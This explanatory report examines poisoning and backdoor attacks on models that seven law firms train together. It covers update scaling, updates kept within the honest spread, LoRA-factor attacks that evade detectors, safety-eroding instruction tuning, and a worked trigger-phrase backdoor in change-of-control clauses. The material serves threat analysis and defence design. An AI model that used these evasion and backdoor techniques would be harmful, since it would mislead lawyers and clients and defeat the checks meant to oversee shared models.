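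A label can also be right for the firm that applied it and wrong for the others. California law voids most clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, whereas English courts enforce reasonable ones. A firm with a Californian practice would sensibly rate such a clause as high risk for the employer. If the other six firms have few clauses of this kind, their updates will do little to offset that rating, and the shared model may apply it to English contracts too.

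Averaging is a weak defence against this sort of error. In a simplified case, one parameter controls the rating, the Californian firm moves it to its preferred value in every round, and the other six leave it unchanged. Each round closes a seventh of the remaining gap between the shared value and the Californian firm's, so the share left after *t* rounds is (6/7)ᵗ. After 20 rounds, the number used for most tasks in the Chinese court experiments, less than 5% of the gap remains. In a real network each parameter affects many outputs, so the other firms' updates would undo some of the change. But an error that no other firm's data contradicts can survive averaging even if nobody exaggerates it.

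### Flipping labels

Label flipping introduces such errors deliberately. In the simplest version, the attacker numbers the *C* labels from 0 to *C* − 1 and, if *C* is even, replaces each label *y* with *C* − 1 − *y*. With eight clause types, type 0 becomes type 7, type 1 becomes type 6, and so on. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tried a version in which the attacker trains a stand-in for the shared model on honest data, then gives each example the label that the stand-in rates least likely. The more damaging version varied by dataset. More flipped examples produced larger and more harmful updates.

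An attacker that can only change its training data has limited influence, because its update has to come from running the training program on some set of examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data can produce a gradient of 50, although a participant that edits its update could submit 50 directly.

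Label flipping had little effect in these tests. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of participants poisoned their data. In a simulated federation of 50 organisations, data poisoning had no noticeable effect even under plain averaging.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' test with organisations is limited evidence about a hostile law firm. They imagined banks or hospitals that train on whatever their customers supply, with a small share of the customers supplying mislabelled data. Even when they put all the bad customers into a few organisations, the honest organisations outweighed those few. One law firm in a group of seven has 14.3% of the weight, compared with 2% for one organisation in 50.

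### Multiplying an update by seven

A firm that edits its update directly can cancel out the averaging. Let *X* be the model that firm *n* wants everybody to have. With *n* equally weighted firms, the coordinator adds up the updates Δₖ, divides the sum by *n* and adds the result to the old model *W*ᵗ⁻¹. Setting the new model equal to *X* and solving for the attacker's own update gives

$$\Delta_n=n\,(X-W^{t-1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Delta_k .$$

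The attacker doesn't know the other firms' updates. Near the end of training, however, the honest firms' updates roughly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them and send *n*(*X* − *W*ᵗ⁻¹). The coordinator divides this by *n*, which leaves the attacker's full deviation in the shared model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* introduced this method as "model replacement".

Suppose a parameter is at 0.50 and the attacker wants it at 0.62. If the attacker sends the difference, 0.12, and the six honest changes add up to −0.01, averaging the seven changes moves the parameter only to 0.516. If the attacker multiplies the difference by seven and sends 0.84, the parameter moves to 0.619.

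When firms have unequal weights, the attacker multiplies its update by the total amount of data divided by its own amount, as *Attack of the Tails* (2020) sets out. A firm that falsely claims 30,000 of the consortium's 60,000 clauses would only have to double its update, which would also make the attack harder to notice.

An update scaled up sevenfold is easy to spot if the coordinator can see each update separately. The usual measure is the update's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes. If the attacker's update was of normal length before scaling, it's about seven times as long as anyone else's afterwards, and a few lines of code would find it. But the experiments in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* used a factor of 100, so an attacker in a small consortium has a much smaller increase to hide.

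The attacker may not need the full factor either, since the backdoor worked well with less scaling in the same experiments. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) found that honest participants' deviations didn't cancel out as the formula assumes, and used factors between 1 and the number of participants. The factor had to be higher when participants had similar data. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) multiplied updates by 5 and by 10, but the attack succeeded only slightly more often than without scaling, and the model became less accurate.

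An attacker that only wants to wreck the model can skip this fine-tuning. Shejwalkar and colleagues attack plain averaging by multiplying a harmful update by a constant such as 10²⁰, and one such update destroys the shared model. The consortium would notice at once and could restore the previous round's copy.

### A backdoor in a change-of-control clause

A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model keeps working. In the image experiments from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the attacker wanted the model to classify cars with some unusual feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. The coordinator drew ten of the 100 participants for each round. The attacker had between 9 and 27 training images with each feature, and mixed them with correctly labelled pictures so that the model would learn the difference.

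A single scaled update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% in one round without changing accuracy on ordinary images. Poisoning the data without scaling the update did not plant the backdoor in a single round. Over repeated rounds, an attacker that controlled 1% of participants and scaled its updates did as well as one that controlled 20% and only poisoned data.

A legal version might work as follows, though nobody has tested it. A change-of-control clause lets one party end a contract if somebody takes over the other. It matters most to a client that is about to buy a company, because the contracts it is paying for may end when the sale completes. Suppose one of the seven firms wants the model to rate these clauses as low risk whenever they contain the words "by whatever means effected".

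The firm takes 300 change-of-control clauses, inserts a trigger phrase into each, and labels them low risk. It adds its ordinary clauses, including change-of-control clauses that lack the phrase and are correctly labelled high risk. It trains the model until it reproduces both sets of labels, multiplies the update by seven, and sends it.

The consortium then tests the new model on 10,000 clauses. Perhaps 300 of them concern change of control, and three of those contain the phrase. If the model gets these three wrong and its other answers don't change, its accuracy falls from, say, 90.00% to 89.97%, which is less than it might vary between two ordinary rounds. If the phrase doesn't occur in the test set, accuracy doesn't fall at all. The usual measures show how well a model does its task, but not what else it has learned. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, even ten backdoors planted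 at once lowered a word-prediction model's accuracy on its main task by less than 1%.

The coordinator sends the same model to all seven firms. At an honest firm, a lawyer reviewing 2,000 contracts for a client's acquisition reads every clause that the model rates as high risk and samples the rest. The model doesn't rate the clause with the phrase as high risk, and the clause isn't in her sample, so she never reads it. The client buys the company, and the company's largest customer then uses the clause to end its contract. The honest firm would find nothing wrong with its own training data, because the error came from another firm's data.

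The attacking firm also receives the corrupted model, but it knows which phrase triggers the error. It could choose which deals the error affects by writing the phrase into contracts it drafts. Or it could pick a phrase already common in one industry's contracts, so the error occurs without further effort.

Further honest training tends to overwrite a backdoor. In the word-prediction tests, where the attacker chose which word the model would suggest after a certain sentence, even a fairly poor backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. Rare trigger sentences lasted longer than common ones, probably because honest participants seldom had them in their data. Backdoors planted late in training also lasted longer than early ones. *CRFL* (2021) treats the shared model as infected from the attack onwards, even if the attackers train honestly afterwards. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning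 Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), however, says that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish.

A law firm has better opportunities than the attackers in these tests. It takes part in every round, so it can renew the backdoor in any round, or wait until the last round to insert it, after which no honest update will overwrite it. It might not have to scale its update. Unscaled poisoning was very slow in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, partly because the coordinator seldom selected the attacker. If no other firm's clauses contain the phrase, an unscaled backdoor could build up over the rounds in the same way as the Californian rating.

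### Updates that stay within the normal spread

Once coordinators could discard updates that were obviously too large, researchers began to design harmful ones that would pass as honest. Gilad Baruch and colleagues published an early method, *A Little Is Enough*, in 2019. For each parameter *j*, the attacker takes the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of the honest changes, and sends

$$m_j=\mu_j\pm z\,\sigma_j ,$$

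with *z* small enough for the value to look normal. If the honest changes to a parameter average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.010, the attacker might send 0.010. Some honest firm has probably sent a value at least as far from the mean. The push on any one parameter is small, but the attacker applies it to all of them, in every round.

A malicious update can get past a coordinator that tries to keep only typical updates. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *EnCAgg* that honest updates can be scattered and look like outliers, while well-made malicious ones sit close together and pass as honest. A coordinator might therefore reject an honest update from a firm that specialises in shipping law and accept a malicious one.

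Minghong Fang and colleagues (2020) adapted the attack to the coordinator's aggregation rule, which the attacker has to know. One such rule, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The attacker shifts an honest update in a harmful direction and adjusts the shift until Krum selects the result. Against a rule that drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter, the attacker sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean.

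Shejwalkar and Houmansadr removed that requirement in 2021. In their Min-Max attack, the harmful update *m* goes as far as it can while satisfying

$$\max_i\lVert m-\Delta_i\rVert\le\max_{i,j}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert ,$$

where the Δs are honest updates. In words, the harmful update may be no further from any honest one than the two most different honest updates are from each other.

Heterogeneous data lets this attacker send a more extreme update and still satisfy the Min-Max condition. Suppose five honest firms would change some parameter by +0.02, while a shipping specialist, also honest, would change it by −0.04. If the seventh firm honestly sends +0.02, the average is 0.0114. If it instead sends −0.04, the same value as the specialist, it satisfies the condition and the average drops to 0.0029, which removes three-quarters of the progress on that parameter.

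These attacks require some knowledge of the honest participants' updates. The attacker either sees them or estimates them from several participants it controls. A single law firm sees only its own update and the shared model.

### An attack that needs no accomplices

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) designed *XFED* to work with only that information. Each attacker goes through four steps:

1. It trains honestly and computes its honest update.
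2. It takes the exact opposite direction.
3. It looks back at how much the shared model has changed between rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the typical distance from that median. The length of the resulting list of numbers sets the size of the push.
4. It adds a push of that size, in the opposite direction, to its honest update.

If the push is three times as long as the honest update, for example, the attacker sends an update twice the honest length in the wrong direction. The method assumes the coordinator will accept updates on roughly the scale of the shared model's past changes. Attackers don't have to contact one another, because they all follow the same steps.

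Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10), shopping records (Purchase-100) and movement data from phones (HAR). The main tests had 30 to 200 participants, 20% of them attackers. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points for MNIST (20 attackers among 100 participants) and HAR (6 among 30).

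| How the coordinator combines updates | Loss on MNIST | Loss on HAR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 60.1 |
| Median of each parameter | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Mean after dropping extreme values | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Multi-Krum, which averages the most central updates | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| FLAME, which filters out distant updates | 79.2 | 56.2 |
| FLTrust, which compares updates with a small trusted dataset | 7.4 | 1.8 |

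Without an attack, accuracy was between 93% and 97% in every row. With the attack, plain averaging left the digit classifier at about 14%, when guessing would give 10%. FLAME did little better, presumably because the attack keeps the malicious updates within the range that such filters accept.

Of the six datasets, HAR (human activity recognition) most resembles a group of law firms, because each participant is a real person with their own way of moving. Mouri and colleagues divided the other datasets evenly among participants by default. When they made the division less even, accuracy without an attack fell, and the attack reduced it by less.

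Further tests on MNIST varied the share of attackers from 1% to 30%. At 5%, XFED already defeated several of the defences, including FLAME. One firm in seven is about 14%, between that share and the 20% in the table, but every test had at least 30 participants. It's hard to say what would happen with seven, because the coordinator would have only six honest updates to judge what is normal.

The claim that XFED outperforms older attacks is less reliable than the losses in the table. Two of the test configurations had different accuracy before the attack, yet Min-Max and Baruch's method each show the same losses in both, to two decimal places, under five aggregation rules. These repeated losses look like a copying error. XFED's losses differ between the two configurations.

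### Whether anyone would do this

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that much of the research assumes attackers far stronger than a real federation would face. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach the 25% share that some papers assume. They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of participants for poisoned data and 0.01% for altered updates. At those levels, they said, even plain averaging produces an accurate model, because the coordinator selects no attackers in most rounds.

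Their figures for altered updates aren't entirely consistent. For handwriting, with 0.01% of participants attacking, the introduction reports that accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4%, but the results section reports a fall of about 2 points. They also found that simple defences, such as limiting the length of each update, kept losses very small when a realistic share of participants attacked.

One study did not test altered updates in training between organisations because it considered them impractical. An attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital with professional IT staff and stay there throughout the training. According to the study, a plausible attack would require a strong incentive, and either several organisations willing to breach their contracts together or one willing to hack illegally.

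This argument applies to outsiders, but a consortium member doesn't have to break in. It runs the training software on its own computers and only has to change the numbers before sending them. It also needs no accomplices, since one firm of seven is already a larger share than the attackers in most of these tests would need. Random selection offers no protection either, because all seven firms take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues' own results show that under plain averaging, the shared model can stop learning once the coordinator selects one participant that sends altered updates.

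Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that a company might sabotage a competitor's model, and note that the victim may never find out. If an attack holds a model's accuracy at 80% when it could have reached 85%, its users will assume that 80% is the best available. The seven firms would have the same difficulty because they have no model trained on their pooled files for comparison.

Deliberate sabotage may well be rare, because the firms know one another and a firm caught planting a backdoor would lose far more than it could gain from a rival's misreading of a few clauses. But the threat of a lawsuit for breach of contract deters only a firm that expects somebody to trace the damage, and a well-hidden backdoor is difficult to trace. The threat also does nothing to prevent errors from a mislabelled template that nobody knows is wrong.

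Later work has only partly answered *Back to the Drawing Board*. Mouri and colleagues reject what they describe as its conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. Their tests don't settle the question, because even the smallest share of attackers they tested, 1%, is a hundred times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for altered updates. The two papers largely agree about federations of organisations. Mouri and colleagues also call coordinated attacks there unrealistic, arguing that an attacker would have to breach several secure networks. The scenario they describe in detail is malware that infects phones, so they don't consider a dishonest member either.

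*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* calls model replacement effective but considers slow poisoning over many rounds more realistic, because the attacker needs no special access. Any law firm in the consortium could do this. In *Federated Learning Security*, Martinez del Rincon and Alouani of Queen's University Belfast describe planned tests that would include attacks designed to mimic legitimate updates, but they concentrate on large numbers of small devices rather than a few institutions.

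The attackers in *EnCAgg* behave more like a calculating rival, deciding in each round whether to poison their update or send an honest one to gain trust. The paper's defence requires the coordinator to know at least two participants that are certainly honest, and seven competing law firms might struggle to agree on which two participants to trust.

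## Poisoning a language model that firms fine-tune together

A clause classifier can only go wrong by picking the wrong label from a list. The seven firms might also want a language model that summarises leases, answers questions about contracts and drafts new clauses. A bad update to that model can do harm in many more ways, most of them harder to count than wrong labels.

The firms would take an existing language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. The poisoning experiments below used general chat data and general questions, so applying their results to legal work is an inference.

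### Why firms would exchange adapters

Modern language models are so large that they are awkward to send back and forth. Wu and colleagues calculate that the Llama models they compared have 10 to 118 times as many parameters as BERT, an older model closely related to the one in the Chinese court experiments. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so each firm would upload 1.6 terabytes over 100 rounds. A law firm could manage that, but getting enough computer memory to train all 8 billion parameters would be harder.

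Firms can avoid both problems by training an adapter and leaving the original model frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of numbers. For a frozen matrix *W*₀, LoRA uses

$$W=W_0+BA ,$$

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536. The product *BA* is as large as *W*₀, but it can express only a limited range of changes.

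In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with adapters of 3.41 million parameters, about 0.04% of the model. Each adapter takes up about 7 megabytes. Training needed 20.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end card can provide.

### FedJudge, a first attempt with legal data

*FedJudge* applied this method to law in 2023. The researchers started with Baichuan-7B, a Chinese language model, and gave each of three simulated clients an adapter of rank 4. The court client had 47,303 training examples, each pairing the facts of a case with the court's opinion. The consultation client had 13,000 answered questions from the public, and the reasoning client had 6,000 legal problems. In each of five rounds, the clients trained their adapters and the coordinator averaged them, weighting each adapter by its client's number of examples.

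That weighting gave the court client 71% of the influence and the reasoning client 9%. A systematic error in the court data would have dominated the shared model, which is another argument for giving the seven law firms equal weights.

The researchers also tried to stop clients from overwriting what the others had contributed. From the second round on, they estimated how important each shared parameter was and penalised changes to the important ones. The scores below are BERTScores, which measure how similar a generated text is to a reference answer.

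| Model | Court opinions | Consultations | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-7B without fine-tuning | 72.8 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| Client trains alone | 82.6 | 63.0 | 75.0 |
| One model trained on pooled data | 77.7 | 62.3 | 75.5 |
| Shared model, plain averaging | 81.4 | 63.5 | 73.5 |
| Shared model with the penalty | 82.1 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| Client's personal version with the penalty | 84.2 | 64.3 | 74.6 |

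The two shared models outperformed models that clients trained alone only on consultations. The personal versions also did so on court opinions, but the reasoning client would still have done slightly better by training alone. These gains are small for the effort of federating, although the clients differed from one another more than seven commercial firms would.

The scores are weak evidence that the answers were legally correct. ChatGPT had written the reference answers for the reasoning problems, so a high score there means the model's answers resemble ChatGPT's. Three annotators who knew both law and computer science rated 100 consultation answers from 1 to 5. The penalty raised the average for usefulness from 3.63 to 3.92, and the personal version scored 4.11. The annotators also rated fluency but did not score accuracy separately.

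*FedJudge* didn't test any attacks. Its penalty wouldn't stop a saboteur, because each client applies the penalty on its own computers and could switch it off.

### Why averaging the factors gives the wrong answer

Each firm sends the coordinator *B* and *A*, but only their product *BA* changes the model. Averaging the *B*s and the *A*s separately, which is the obvious way to combine them, generally gives a different result from averaging the firms' products.

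Suppose each firm sends two factors that are single numbers, (1, 1) from one firm and (3, 3) from another. Their products are 1 and 9, which average 5. If the coordinator averages the factors first, it gets 2 and 2, and the product is 4.

*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) explains the difference with a formula. If firm *i* has weight *p*ᵢ, then

$$\bar B\bar A=\sum_i p_i^2\,B_iA_i+\sum_{i\neq j}p_ip_j\,B_iA_j .$$

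In the example, the firms' own products contribute (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, and the mixed products contribute (3 + 3)/4 = 1.5. With seven equally weighted firms, the firms' own products carry only a seventh of the total weight. The other six-sevenths falls on one firm's *B* multiplied by another firm's *A*, which nobody trained to work together. These mixed products do little harm if the firms' factors are nearly the same, but *CFLoRA* (2026) warns that the error compounds from round to round.

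Coordinators average the factors anyway because the firms need a *B* and an *A* to continue training. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) argues that the coordinator can't split the average product back into factors. It can't do so exactly at the same rank, because the average of seven products of rank 8 may have a rank of up to 56. But there are several ways around this:

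- *FLoRA* (2024) places the firms' factors side by side instead of averaging them. This gives the exact sum of the products, but the combined adapter grows with the number of firms.
- *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages the factors and adds the missing difference to the frozen weights. In the example with single numbers, it would add 1.
- *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) averages the products and compresses the result back to the original rank. On that medical data, the compressed version kept an average of 94.6% of what the paper calls the update's singular-value energy, a measure of how much of a matrix survives.

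### How a bad product can pass separate checks

A coordinator that inspects the factors separately can miss a harmful update. Suppose three honest firms send (1, 3) and three send (3, 1), so each product is 3. A malicious firm sends (3, 3). Each 3 matches what three honest firms sent in that position, so neither number looks unusual, but their product is 9.

Checking only the products also fails if the coordinator averages the factors separately. Suppose six honest firms each send (1, 1) and the malicious firm sends (7, 1/7). Every product is 1, so the check finds nothing unusual, but the averaged factors are about 1.86 and 0.88, which multiply to 1.63. The malicious firm has increased the shared change by 63%. The coordinator can prevent this by multiplying each firm's factors first, then checking and averaging the products.

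Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned this weakness into an attack in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*. Before the federation starts, the attacker trains an adapter on wrong answers to use as a target. In each round, the attacker estimates from earlier rounds how much honest factors vary, then moves its own *B* and *A* as close to the target as that variation allows. Each round's changes are small, but they accumulate.

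The attack was tested on five language models, with two malicious clients out of ten. Every client took part in every round, much as law firms would. One detector checked the length of the updates, another looked for clients that behaved too much alike, and a third looked for unusual patterns across the updates. None identified more than 1.2% of the malicious updates.

The amount of harm the attack did is less clear. The paper reports that factual errors rose by more than 800% for one model, but this was an increase from 0.81% to 7.56% on one group of topics. For another model, its text reports a fall in answer quality on a standard measure, but the results table shows a rise. The weakness in separate checks follows from the arithmetic and does not depend on these results.

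### Training a shared model on harmful answers

Data poisoning also works on language models. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good responses, so a malicious participant only has to supply bad responses.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Seven clients held examples of ordinary chatbot conversations, and three held dangerous requests paired with answers that complied. Each client had 500 examples. The coordinator picked three clients at random for each of 100 rounds.

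They then sent the shared model harmful requests, and another language model judged whether its responses were safe. With conversations from the LMSYS-Chat collection and harmful answers from the public BeaverTails dataset, the share of safe responses fell from 66% to 26%. With harmful answers generated by a language model, it fell to 11%. The model's helpfulness score hardly changed, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

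Ye and colleagues also tried six existing defences, most of which compare the clients' updates. These helped little, probably because ordinary and harmful examples both teach the model to answer directly and in detail, so the updates look alike. In one test, Krum gave two honest clients no weight. One defence improved safety by 15 percentage points on a simpler test that looks for certain phrases, so the abstract understates the defences' effect when it gives their maximum improvement as 4 points. Even so, the model was still far less safe than without the attack.

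Tao and colleagues repeated the attack on newer models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and varied the number of attackers. On Llama 3.1, with the LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails datasets, 76% of responses were safe when all ten clients were honest. Two malicious clients reduced this to 21% and five to 8%, so most of the drop came from the first two. Neither paper tested a malicious share as low as one in seven, but two in seven is close to the three in ten below.

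| Share of safe responses, 3 of 10 clients malicious | No attack | Plain averaging | Best older defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat | 66% | 26% | 28% | 84% |
| Ye and colleagues, WildChat | 43% | 12% | 14% | 82% |
| Tao and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat | 76% | 15% | 21% | 77% |
| Tao and colleagues, WildChat | 54% | 8% | 8% | 51% |

The harmful answers in all four rows come from BeaverTails. WildChat is another collection of chatbot conversations. Tao and colleagues' rows are for Llama 3.1.

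### What the new defences need to know

Ye and colleagues repair the model after training instead of trying to find the malicious clients. After the last round, the coordinator trains the shared adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples of safe and ordinary answers. A separate language model wrote the examples used for the results in the table. The extra training made the model safer than it had been without an attack, with little loss of helpfulness.

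The repair works because the coordinator knows what kind of harm to correct. It can easily generate refusals to help build a bomb, but generating the right answer to every legal question that a rival might have targeted is much harder, especially when the error depends on a secret phrase. The coordinator could retrain the model on correct contract work in general, but couldn't tell whether this had removed the error.

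Tao and colleagues look for malicious updates instead. They train a simple classifier on labelled examples of harmless and harmful updates before the federation starts, then use its scores to give suspicious clients less weight. In their most effective version, each client also trains a second adapter solely for the classifier to inspect. This version kept the share of safe responses between 75% and 77% on Llama 3.1 even when half the clients were malicious. It added five minutes to a training run of 2 hours and 35 minutes, but doubled the memory required.

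The classifier may not work as well between law firms, for several reasons. Tao and colleagues trained it on other examples from the same datasets that their attackers used, so its training data resembled the attack. They acknowledge that it needs retraining for each new language model, and that all participants must start from the same random numbers.

The most serious problem for a consortium is that each client trains the second adapter on its own computers, so a dishonest firm could train that adapter on honest examples and poison the main one. The classifier also reads only the *B* factors from the first of the model's many layers. A firm that edits its update could therefore put the harmful change in *A* or in a later layer. The attackers in the experiment only trained on bad data, so the results don't show whether the defence would stop either attack.

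Nobody can tell what an adapter is for by looking at its parameters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes LoRA weights as difficult to inspect for hidden backdoors. Research on backdoors in federated fine-tuning is also at an early stage, and *FedGraph* (October 2026) calls the impact of these backdoors underexplored.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

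*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence that poisoning a larger model, trained on more data, takes about the same number of poisoned samples as poisoning a smaller one. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

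The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a string of random words and word fragments. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

This result covers only a crude behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to measure but also easy to notice. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours might need more data. They got a similar result when they continued training an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor.

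Souly and colleagues mainly studied pre-training, in which a developer builds a model from a huge collection of text. But they also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

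In each of these experiments, one developer trained one model on one collection of data, so none of them was federated. In a consortium, averaging the firms' updates may weaken a backdoor planted by one firm, but that firm can scale up its update or repeat the attack in every round, which someone who only plants documents on the internet cannot do.

The figure of 250 therefore doesn't apply to the seven firms, but the experiments still suggest that a small percentage of poisoned data is no reason to assume that the model is safe. If each firm has 5,000 clauses, 250 poisoned ones are only 0.7% of the consortium's data.

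### Errors that would matter in legal text

Ye et al. and Tao et al. measured whether a model helps with dangerous requests. A law firm would worry more about fluent, plausible work with errors that hurt a client.

A wrong risk rating is the outcome closest to what researchers have tested. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, a trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Changing a rating from high to low would also reverse a single decision, but the experiment doesn't show how many poisoned contracts that would take.

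An omission is harder to notice. If a summary of a lease leaves out the landlord's right to end it early, the summary still reads well, and a lawyer would have to check the lease to find the problem. Dong and colleagues counted answers that broke off after a few words, which is a different failure from leaving one clause out of an otherwise complete summary.

The model might also invent a case or a statute. The factual errors that Dong and colleagues report are the nearest equivalent, although they come from general questions. A lawyer can look up a citation, so the error is relatively easy to catch. Proving that a rival caused it would be harder, because language models also invent authorities when no one has poisoned them. Published examples can be hard to check, however. One of *FedJudge*'s sample answers cites "Article X of the Criminal Law" for two different crimes, so a reader can't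 tell which provisions it refers to.

A patient rival's best choice is probably to slant the model's drafting. Suppose the model drafts slightly weaker indemnities whenever the buyer is a private equity fund. Each clause would be lawful and something a competent lawyer might have written, and only a comparison of many drafts would reveal the pattern. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. This suggests that such an attack could work, although the experiment tested how a model judges text rather than how it drafts contracts.

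A slant could also enter through honest firms. Their files contain many documents that opposing lawyers drafted, and a model trained on those files learns from that wording too. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites research by Zhao and colleagues in which honest participants unknowingly held poisoned examples. The poisoned examples made up less than 10% of the training data, yet the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time, and defences designed to catch malicious participants missed it.

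*ProtegoFed* (2026) proposes a defence in which honest participants use information from the whole federation to find poison in their own data. The seven firms would then be checking their old contracts as well as each other. A law firm that regularly negotiates against all seven could influence their shared model through those contracts without joining the consortium.

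## Checking who may send updates

An outside firm can send updates only by joining the consortium, impersonating a member, or tampering with a member's messages. Ordinary identity checks and cryptography prevent most of this, but they don't assess the quality of a genuine member's updates.

The admission steps below mostly follow FLARE, NVIDIA's open-source framework for federated learning. Its documentation uses hospitals as examples, but the steps don't depend on what the data is about, so they should also work for law firms.

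| Step | Attack it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the firm and whoever signs for it | A stranger applying in a firm's name | A real firm that means harm |
| Issue keys | Impersonation by anyone without the key | Anyone who steals the key |
| Authenticate both ends of each connection | A fake coordinator or participant, and alteration in transit | Alteration at a point where a firm decrypts its own traffic |
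| Sign each update with its round number and model version | Replay, and alteration after signing | A harmful update that the firm itself signs |
| Revoke lost keys | Further use of a stolen key | Updates sent before anyone noticed the theft |

### Admitting a firm and issuing its keys

Someone has to confirm that the applicant is the law firm it claims to be and that the person applying has authority to commit the firm. FLARE leaves these checks to people. NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* guide describes a project administrator approving a request that states the participant's name, organisation and type, but it describes no check of these details against an outside record. For a law firm, the administrator could look up the applicant in the regulator's public register and phone a partner on the number listed there, not the one in the application.

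OpenFL's *InfoSec Overview*, which documents a similar framework, says the organisation hosting the coordinator usually verifies each participant's identity. If one of the seven firms hosted it, that firm would decide which of its competitors could join.

An admitted firm needs a private key, which it keeps secret and uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which others use to check the signatures. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named participant. FLARE's distributed procedure works as follows:

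1. The firm creates its keys and sends the administrator a request that doesn't contain the private key.
2. The administrator signs a certificate with the federation's root key and returns it, together with the root certificate.
3. The administrator gives the firm the root certificate's fingerprint, a short code computed from it, through a separate trusted channel such as a phone call.
4. The firm's software checks that the fingerprint matches the root certificate it received.

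Without the phone call, someone who intercepted the exchange could send the firm a package signed with a different root key and direct the firm to a fake coordinator. The software doesn't require this check, so the consortium should make it a rule.

FLARE also has a centralised procedure, in which the administrator creates everyone's keys and hands them out in "startup kits". This is simpler, but an administrator who kept copies of the keys could send updates in any firm's name, so competing firms should prefer to create their own.

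### Signing updates as well as connections

By default, a FLARE participant and the coordinator each prove that they hold the private key for their certificate before they exchange anything. This is mutual TLS, a two-way version of the encryption that protects websites. NVIDIA's *Communication Security* describes a further check in which the coordinator gives each participant a signed token at login and the participant attaches it to every later message.

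The token identifies the sender but doesn't depend on the message's contents. If a firm's outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that decrypts it, inspects it and encrypts it again, an intruder at the proxy could change the numbers in an update without changing the token. NVIDIA requires firms that arrange their own connections to keep messages intact, but doesn't describe participants signing the update itself.

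Flower, the framework behind the legal benchmark with five clients, has a similar gap. According to its *Authenticate SuperNodes*, each participant signs the time of its request, which prevents an intruder from reusing an old request. The signature covers only the time, not the update itself. Flower's automatic mode lets any computer connect, so the consortium would need the managed mode, which admits only participants with registered keys.

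The seven firms should therefore add their own signatures. Each firm would sign a short record containing its name, the round number, and fingerprints of the shared model it received and of its update. If anyone changes the update afterwards, its fingerprint will no longer match the one in the signed record.

The round number prevents replay, the resending of a genuine old message. Updates tend to be large early in training, so without it, an intruder who recorded a firm's update in round 2 and substituted it in round 18 could push the model far in an outdated direction, even though the update came from an honest firm.

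The fingerprint of the shared model is necessary because round numbers can repeat. If the consortium discovers a bad update in round 9 and goes back to the model from round 8, it will run round 9 twice, and an update from the first run could pass as current. The fingerprints would also reveal whether the coordinator had sent different models to different firms. A firm could still put a new round number on its own old update and sign it again.

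### Lost keys

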